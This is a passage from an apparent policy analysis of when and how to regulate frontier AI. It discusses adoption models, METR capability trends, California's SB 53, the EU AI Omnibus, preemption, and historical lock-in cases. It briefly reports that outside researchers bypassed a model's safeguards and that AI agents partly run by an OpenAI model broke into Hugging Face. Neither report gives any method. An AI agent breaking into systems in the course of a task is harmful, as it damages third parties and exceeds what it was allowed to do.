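Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work this out for a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows more productive faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. When the damage would exceed the benefits, a sector should adopt the new technology only if

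gain now > μ × λ × η × S

where μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back, and S is what the sector would lose by being stuck. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. The case for caution in this model therefore comes entirely from irreversibility.

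Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, so adoption should start slowly, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later. But the estimate falls slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without one, the chance is still about 8%. The example also assumes that a disaster would leave half the sectors that had adopted the new technology stuck with it, and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

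In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, because it also does more damage when people misuse it and the loss from a short delay is small compared with a very large future gain. If the possible damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption instead. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, and they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Like other rules on how people use AI, this would do little to prevent misuse in private conversations.

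Acemoglu and Lensman describe their work as a first attempt. A particularly important assumption in their model is that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how little they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people learn about harms only by using AI, and that wider use reveals them sooner.

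Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that a harmful AI would also do damage of 4 in each, and that the chance of harm is 30%. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2, so a cautious government might refuse to allow full use. But full use would reveal whether the AI was harmful, and society could stop using it if it was. If the AI was safe, which has a 70% chance, the second period would bring a benefit of 0.9 after a discount for the delay. That adds 0.63 to the expected value, for a total of 0.43, so learning justifies the expected loss in the first period. If society couldn't stop using a harmful AI, the total would be −0.38, and full use would be a mistake. Gans finds that even in the irreversible case, limited use can sometimes be worthwhile as an experiment.

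Gans is mainly concerned with harms that earlier technologies also caused, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. It is hard to predict in a laboratory how millions of students or voters will respond to a chatbot, so public use reveals a great deal about these harms. But public use is a dangerous way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic. Developers can learn something about that risk from an uplift study, without anyone making a virus.

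Other dangers fall between the two. Anthropic and the government tested Fable 5 for weeks before its release, but outside researchers still found a way past its safeguards within days. A developer that gives a closed model to a small group of monitored users can learn from them and still withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights may learn even more, but it can no longer withdraw the model. Both economic models therefore support stricter early rules for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights, than for an ordinary release to customers.

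### Five doublings in 18 months

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

METR measures AI progress by the "time horizon" of the best models, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the models complete about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. Most of the SAFE Act takes effect after an 18-month delay, which is long enough for five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. If the trend held, time horizons would grow from 27 hours to 864 hours,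 or about five months of full-time work, during the delay.

The trend used to be slower. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in 18 months, to roughly 160 hours.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, time horizons would still grow by a factor of between about 23 and 47 in 18 months. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because METR has little data on how long people take to complete the longest tasks. A systematic error in that data could mean that the true time horizons are more than double or less than half the estimates.

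A model that can handle tasks 32 times as long isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

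Forecasters also struggle to keep up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to Cotra's original guess, though METR had changed its tasks by then. Legislators who read Cotra in January and again in March would have got quite different impressions of how much time they had.

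Some government action is much faster than the AI Act. California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, and most of the law took effect three months later. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes. Companies can also react quickly. By late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But the fastest actions had the least public scrutiny, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time.

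Rapid progress both strengthens and weakens the case for early rules. It raises p, because the danger may arrive sooner, but it also raises q, because a rule written today is more likely to fit later models badly. If both doubled in the earlier example, to 4% and 60%, the expected benefit would rise to $4 billion and the cost to only $1.7 billion. With a k of $10 billion, however, the cost would be $6.5 billion, still more than the benefit. Fast progress is a much better argument for rules that officials can revise than for detailed, fixed ones.

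### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that society will change more slowly than AI models, even though the models are improving quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. A better method has little effect until companies turn it into useful products and organisations learn to work with them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and power companies don't hand control to a new system merely because it does well on a benchmark. Society would then have time to notice and correct most problems.

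Narayanan and Kapoor also think drastic early rules could do harm. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents through measures such as better computer security. Those measures would help whether an attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all.

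In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. In the formula, their view corresponds to a low p and a high k. A compromise rule could be too weak to help if they are wrong and damaging if they are right.

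Other critics focus on how little legislators know. *The Pacing Problem the Collingridge Dilemma Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge as writing that a technology's social consequences "cannot be predicted" early in its life. Taken literally, that is an argument against any detailed early rule. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive mandates risk "freezing early assumptions into law". The harm can begin before a rule exists. Gans cites research that found a 35% fall in patents on medical implants after an extension of product liability became possible.

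Air travel shows how well a society can learn from experience. In 1959, a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the odds have since improved to about 1 in 29 million. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures to show that regulation works. But investigators learned from accidents much of what the rules needed to cover, and nobody could have written those rules when aircraft were new.

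Eguiluz and colleagues also describe the harm that can come before this kind of learning. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities because of the drug thalidomide, and the United States then required much stricter trials. A society can survive such a tragedy and write a better law afterwards, but it might not be able to after a catastrophe caused by AI. This is the main weakness in any comparison of AI with aircraft and medicines.

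Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also more persuasive about dangers such as unemployment or the automation of hospitals, where many organisations have to change before much happens. It is weaker where the danger doesn't depend on organisations adopting AI, as when a terrorist wants help with a virus or a developer gives its newest model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on a model that was not yet for sale.

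AI research may be the field where adoption is quickest. According to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the study as strong evidence that full automation of AI research was closer than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it. The first conclusion alone should raise p for anyone who had expected decades of gradual change.

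The disagreement about what to do now is narrower than the one about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor consider reducing uncertainty an important policy goal in its own right, and they support gathering more evidence about AI's risks and failures. Their case for waiting therefore counts against licensing and limits on who may have powerful models, but gives little support for opposing incident reports.

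### Preparing powers without using them

A government that waits will still have to act in an emergency, using whatever laws it has. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this to the quick fixes programmers make to finish software on time, which make every later change harder. Governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other purposes and industries. The use of export controls to take Fable 5 offline fits this description.

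In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build the ability to regulate AI now without yet imposing heavy rules, so that they act neither too early nor too late. Governments would hire experts, collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, learn to test models before release, and write definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They reject leaving safety to the market, because companies under competitive pressure may invest too little in it, and strict precaution, because it offers little guidance on what to regulate.

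Their argument assumes that transformative AI might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, that nobody yet knows how best to govern it, that it will eventually need some governance, and that governments take a long time to build the ability to govern well. The last assumption is the most important, because an agency that could hire fifty evaluators and secure access to every frontier model within a month could safely wait until it needed them.

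Preparation reduces p in the formula because it brings forward the date when a later rule could work. Suppose it costs $200 million and cuts the chance that the danger comes first from 2% to 1%. With the earlier figures for r and L, it would be worth 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, which is a good return even for someone who doubts that heavy regulation will ever be necessary. Preparation would also reduce q, since experienced officials should write a better rule.

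Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. That is believable for training officials and for short reports, but their list also includes mandatory government testing before release, which could delay a model by weeks. They also argue that almost anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition would be worthwhile. This argument runs into the problem of the enormous L again, since it would justify far more than the modest programme they recommend.

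Unused legal powers can also be dangerous. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against a single company. A government with more unused powers would have more ways to do this. Legislators could reduce the danger by setting limits when they create a power, such as by authorizing only a short emergency hold that a judge alone could extend.

Officials are at least as likely to make the opposite mistake, hesitating despite having the evidence and legal authority to act, because the model is popular, its developer is powerful, and no disaster has happened yet. A law could require them to respond publicly within a set time whenever a test result crossed a stated threshold, even if they decided to do nothing. Officials could also rehearse an emergency withdrawal with developers once a year to learn how long it takes to reach the right people and switch off a model.

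## Whether early rules lock in poor designs

The case for acting early weakens if bad rules are hard to remove. An early rule or design is locked in when it has become too costly or politically difficult to replace. Lock-in raises the risk of a catastrophe only if the rule leaves the public less safe than it would otherwise have been. A useless reporting requirement that lasts twenty years wastes money but does little other harm, unless it leads companies to act dangerously or keeps legislators from passing something better.

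### How a rule becomes hard to replace

A statute stays in force until legislators find the time and votes to change it. How soon they fix a mistake depends partly on whom it hurts. In 2011 Nevada passed America's first law on driverless cars, but its definition of these cars accidentally covered ordinary new cars that could brake by themselves to avoid a collision. Commentators soon noticed, and the legislature repealed the law and passed one with a more detailed definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

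A law that covers too little is less likely to cause an outcry, because the companies it misses have no reason to complain. Legislative inertia therefore raises catastrophic risk most when a law misses a dangerous system and no official can extend it. California's fixed compute threshold could create this problem, since only the legislature can change it.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it, because new competitors have to pay too. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that government approval of AI models could "calcify into a competitive moat" around established developers. That would hurt competition, but it would raise catastrophic risk only if the protected companies were less careful than the rivals they kept out, or used their position to block stricter rules. Officials might find five large developers easier to supervise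 than fifty small ones. At least one large developer has asked for a stricter rule. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53.

Technical standards can also outlast their usefulness. Once regulators accept a particular test, evaluators train staff to run it, developers build software around it, and customers write it into contracts. If the test consists of written questions about viruses and new models can operate laboratory equipment, they all have to change their work. The danger is greatest if regulators accept no other evidence, because a company then gains little by running a better test. The European Code of Practice reduces this danger by requiring tests that are at least state of the art instead of naming a specific test.

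Other governments may copy a rule along with its mistakes. Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and New York and Illinois copied its definition of a critical safety incident. California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition. If California now widens the definition, the other two states will have to change theirs separately. Copying raises catastrophic risk if the mistake concerns a serious danger and at least one state would have avoided the mistake by writing its own rule.

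International agreements can be even harder to correct. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed a missile that would come down before it completed a full orbit. The Soviet Union did not agree to a ban covering such missiles until 1979.

A federal law can also preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. This raises risk if Congress is slow to strengthen a federal law that is weaker than the state laws it overrides or the ones states would have passed later.

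Finally, people may think that a weak law has solved the problem. Newsom (2024) warned in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a bill covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", and Lyons makes the same objection to federal approval. But an early law can also alert people to a danger by producing evidence of it.

Suppose a strong law would remove half of the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and a weak law would remove a tenth. With no law in place, legislators have a 20% chance each year of passing the strong law, which would take effect the following year. Passing the weak law first might make them complacent and cut that chance to 10%, or the reports it requires might alarm them and raise the chance to 30%. The table shows how much risk each path would remove, measured in years of unregulated risk.

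| Starting point | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 0.82 | 2.77 |
| Weak law, and legislators become complacent | 0.86 | 2.39 |
| Weak law, and its reports alarm legislators | 1.39 | 3.70 |

With these numbers, complacency makes the weak law a mistake over ten years but not over five. Someone who expects the greatest danger to come soon should therefore worry less about a false sense of security. California's experience doesn't fit either path perfectly. The governor sought wider incident reporting less than a year after SB 53 took effect, so officials hadn't become complacent. But they were alarmed by a series of breaches that companies had disclosed publicly, not by reports under the law.

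### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have prohibited developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign over what would have been a de facto national standard.

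Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The bill also took no account of whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. But Newsom rejected waiting for a catastrophe, called for safety rules that could "keep pace with the technology itself", and asked a group of experts for advice. Their work became the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cites among its reasons for acting.

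Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. It kept SB 1047's compute threshold, so it didn't address the complaint that the earlier bill ignored small models, and it also doesn't account for how people use a model. The largest change was to the duties. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or create a new board.

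The year's delay had some benefits. The legislature could draw on expert advice, and the new bill won the support of Anthropic, a leading developer. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, according to the California State Assembly. Newsom may also have been willing to sign only a modest law. But the false sense of security was at least as good a reason to reject SB 53 as to reject SB 1047.

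New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two thresholds as SB 1047, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so a definition from a vetoed bill had already spread to another state. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with language from California's law and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the final law narrower and less punitive than the legislature's version.

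New York, however, also added to what it copied from California. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points to additions on incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight. The financial regulator's power to write rules could be especially useful, because officials can correct some mistakes without waiting for the legislature. Illinois then added a yearly audit, which neither California nor New York requires. New York and Illinois could therefore each copy most of the previous law and still improve part of it.

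The states weakened two strong proposals before either could take effect, then slowly added to the weak law that replaced them. This is poor evidence that early AI laws become rigid, because legislators rewrote New York's law within four months of its signing. But they rewrote it before any company had to comply. These laws may be harder to change once developers, auditors and officials have organised their work around them.

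### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in medical devices. These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems built into regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force six days before the first date. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for the others.

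The practical reason was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A company that wanted to comply in August would have had to guess what some of the requirements meant, and might have had no authority to ask. The European Commission had proposed to start the rules once it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which let companies plan and keep slow standards bodies from delaying the law indefinitely. However, companies may now hope for another postponement if the standards are late again.

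The delay also exempts more systems, because those put on the market before the new dates don't have to meet the rules until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027, for example, can keep selling identical copies after the rules begin. The exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make a system safer. Companies update most AI software often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

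Legislators weakened one duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office power to inspect companies' premises when supervising products that providers build on their own models. A company that obstructs an inspection could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

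The Omnibus left in place the rules that matter most for catastrophic risk. The European Commission confirmed that the AI Office began enforcing the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, on 2 August as planned. The postponed rules mainly cover ordinary uses of AI, so the delay did little to increase the dangers from frontier models. But it shows that political pressure can change a law before anyone knows whether it works.

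Part of that pressure came from concern about competitiveness. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024. None of the AI Act's substantive duties had begun to apply by then. The missing standards were a good reason to postpone the rules, but not evidence about whether the rules would prevent harm. The new ban on sexual images, by contrast, responded to harm that people had already suffered.

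Lawmakers in Europe and the American states have both adapted their early rules and weakened them. A revision is a good sign if it follows evidence about the danger or about how well a rule works, and a bad sign if it only removes whatever companies find expensive. By this test, Illinois's audit and Europe's new ban look like improvements, the Omnibus delay is partly justified, and the loss of the two American bans on unreasonable risk is more worrying. New York's legislators could have made their ban more specific instead of removing it.

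### The early internet

The internet's early designers worked on a government project for a small community of people who trusted one another. They built its first protocols, the rules that let computers exchange data, without strong security. By 2002, when a study sponsored by the US military re-examined the network, its users included commercial service providers, governments and the general public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the security flaws were locked in by then, and cite an estimate that these flaws cost consumers between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP a year. The wide range suggests that the loss is hard to measure.

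The protocols were hard to replace because computers had to keep communicating. A company that adopted a more secure protocol gained little until others adopted it too, and one that dropped the old protocol might be unable to communicate with its customers. AI agents could create the same problem if millions of businesses let them make payments and sign contracts through a shared system with weak identity checks. Fixing the system would then require all those businesses to change together.

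The comparison is weaker for an individual model, because a developer can test a closed model in isolation and withdraw it without asking anyone else to change anything. The case is also a poor argument against early law. Engineers chose the insecure protocols without any statute requiring them, and governments didn't step in while the network was small enough to change easily. If anything, the case suggests that waiting can also lock in a poor design.

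### American nuclear licensing

Nuclear power is a better example for critics of early licensing. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power plant in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a water-cooled reactor adapted from a naval design. Utilities then ordered more plants of the same general type. In 1971 the government published general design criteria for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already approved. A company with a different design, such as a reactor cooled by molten salt, had to work out with officials which criteria applied and what should replace the others.

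The institutions changed slowly too. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split these jobs in 1974. Companies also needed one approval to build a plant and another to operate it, so they could spend billions of dollars before knowing whether they would be allowed to run it. Regulators created a combined licence in 1989 but didn't issue the first one until 2012, partly because hardly any companies wanted to build reactors in between. In 2019 Congress gave the regulator until the end of 2027 to write rules that would suit any type of reactor.

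The Navy had favoured water-cooled reactors before civilian licensing began, and utilities preferred a design engineers already understood, so licensing didn't create this lock-in by itself. The rules then made it harder to switch. They may have kept out some safer reactors, but they also required containment buildings, which limited the release of radiation when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The clearest drawbacks were higher expense, delay and less experimentation.

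Officials could make a similar mistake in AI licensing if they wrote the tests around today's chatbots. A new kind of system might then fail a test that made no sense for it, or pass one that missed its main danger. However, a nuclear plant is expensive to alter and can run for more than 40 years, whereas developers replace their leading models within months. AI regulators will therefore have many more chances to notice that a test no longer fits and, if they have the power, to change it.

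### The Asilomar guidelines

Scientists and officials can relax early precautions, as they did with the rules on recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, and some feared accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous ones wait.

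The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection for laboratories, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned some experiments, such as those that used genes from the most dangerous microbes.

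Further research was reassuring. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even with added genes. Scientists also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA was much less infectious to mice in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially starting in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions.

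The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were easy to revise because they were a condition of funding, not a statute. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 that would have put controls into law, but none passed. The ease of revising the guidelines supports the view that technical details belong in rules that officials can change. It gives less support to voluntary rules for AI, because most early recombinant DNA research took place in universities that depended on public grants. Private companies weren't bound by the guidelines, although many chose to follow them. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, so the threat of losing a research grant would have little effect on them.

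The evidence at the NIH led officials to relax the rules, which pleased the scientists who had to follow them, whereas the evidence about AI agents in 2026 points towards stricter rules, which cost developers money. The Asilomar case therefore shows only that rules can be loosened, and tightening them may still be hard. The tiers in AI developers' safety frameworks are structured like the NIH's levels of protection, but the developers set the tiers themselves.

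### Lock-in without a rule

If legislators wait, companies will make decisions that are hard to reverse. A developer may build its business around giving new models to its own researchers on the day training ends, or around publishing the weights of every model. A later rule against that practice would threaten jobs, investments and products that people use, and the companies would have more money to spend on opposing it. Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to win an AI race appeals to companies that prefer freedom to accountability and to politicians who prefer simple stories. Those motives suggest that waiting won't make the debate neutral, though they don't prove that the companies' arguments are wrong.

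Congress could also block state AI laws and put little in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If it had become law, it would probably have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, and states might have been unable to respond to the hacks of 2026.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed a shorter limit. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on use or deployment. Representative Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the federal standards.

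In return, the federal draft would have applied framework duties similar to California's nationwide, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a long violation could have cost a developer far more under the federal draft. Companies would also have had one national rule to follow instead of three slightly different ones. Supporters could reasonably add that Congress has better access than a state legislature to intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers.

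Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn what is now a minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". If a new danger appeared in 2027, states couldn't pass a law on how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing. Three years is also a long time in AI. If the trend METR reported in November continued, the length of task that models can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

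The history of cigarette warnings supports the critics. The first federal law, passed in 1965, required a mild warning on packages from 1966 and stopped states from requiring a stronger one. A bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones, and Bommasani and colleagues report that tobacco companies fought it. The law's limits on state advertising rules were due to expire in 1969, and as that date approached, the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising. Congress then banned cigarette commercials on radio and television, but it also barred the states from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds, this time with no expiry date. Congress returned part of that power to the states only in 2009.

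An expiry date on preemption therefore does not guarantee that states will get their powers back, since the industry can ask Congress to renew the preemption. The tobacco case also shows the value of allowing lawsuits. States sued the companies over the cost of treating smokers, and a 1998 settlement required payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. A federal AI law that overrode state safety rules would be less dangerous if it left people free to sue.

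Preemption might leave the public safer if Congress also required independent testing and let officials block dangerous models, even if states could add no rules of their own for three years. Congress may be unable to pass such a law without offering companies a single national rule. The trade is much worse if the federal duties only match what the three states already require, because the public would give up the states' ability to respond to new dangers and gain little.

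SB 53 itself preempts any local rule from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Few cities have the expertise to write such a rule, so the loss is probably small. But the clause prevents California cities from restricting frontier AI laboratories the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted recombinant-DNA research at Harvard and MIT. In 1976 the Cambridge city council halted some of that research while a group of residents studied the risks, and it later required safeguards stricter than the NIH's.

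### Keeping rules open to revision

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review the rule, but companies may put off expensive changes hoping it will expire, and opponents can end it just by blocking a vote. The June draft would have renewed a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Many people support that law, but political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal. Sunset clauses are therefore safer for limits on state powers than for safety duties, because a deadlock over those limits returns power to the states instead of removing protection.

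Scheduled reviews keep a rule in force while someone checks it. For example, when California's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations on SB 53, it must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also match federal definitions where they are consistent with the law's purposes, so a weak federal threshold could influence California's. The Institute for Law & AI warns that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. A review would be harder to ignore if the legislature had to vote on the recommendations, though this would also give lobbyists a vote to try to influence every year.

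Legislators can also let officials change the details. In the EU, the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. Either can revoke the Commission's power at any time. The power lasts until August 2029 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it.

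The Commission can change the threshold much faster than legislators can pass a new regulation, but this makes planning harder. A developer might design a training run to stay below the threshold and find that the Commission has lowered it before the run ends. Lobbyists can also shift their attention from elected politicians to officials whose work gets less publicity. Legislators could limit both problems by requiring the Commission to publish its evidence and give notice of routine changes, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

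American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect, but they can sometimes skip these steps. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold slightly weaker chips designed to comply with the limits. Commerce closed this gap in October 2023 with a rule that took effect in less than a week. The chips had been legal to export for most of the previous year because officials still had to notice the problem and decide to act. Faster procedures are therefore of limited use unless agencies also have people watching for new ways around their rules.

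Codes of practice can change faster still. A better test for dangerous biology skills can be added to the European Code without amending the AI Act. But codes have weaker legal force. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve such codes through an implementing act, on the grounds that they have "limited legal effect". Companies can decline to sign, and those that do sign have a strong interest in shaping each revision. The Code therefore works best for testing methods, while the duty to test and the power to withdraw a model need the force of law.

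A clear statement of purpose can help courts apply an old rule to a new technology. SB 53 requires judges to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. That could help with a phrase such as "loss of control", but it doesn't let them apply a threshold of more than 10^26 operations to a model trained with 10^25. An exact number provides certainty, but legislators who use one need to give someone the power to change it.

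Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, some of which might conflict. SB 53 already contains a way to reduce the duplication in incident reporting. California can accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent, so a developer would need to send only one report. A company that chooses the federal system but fails to follow it also breaks California law. If the federal rules no longer meet the standard, the state must withdraw its acceptance, and its own reporting rule would apply again.
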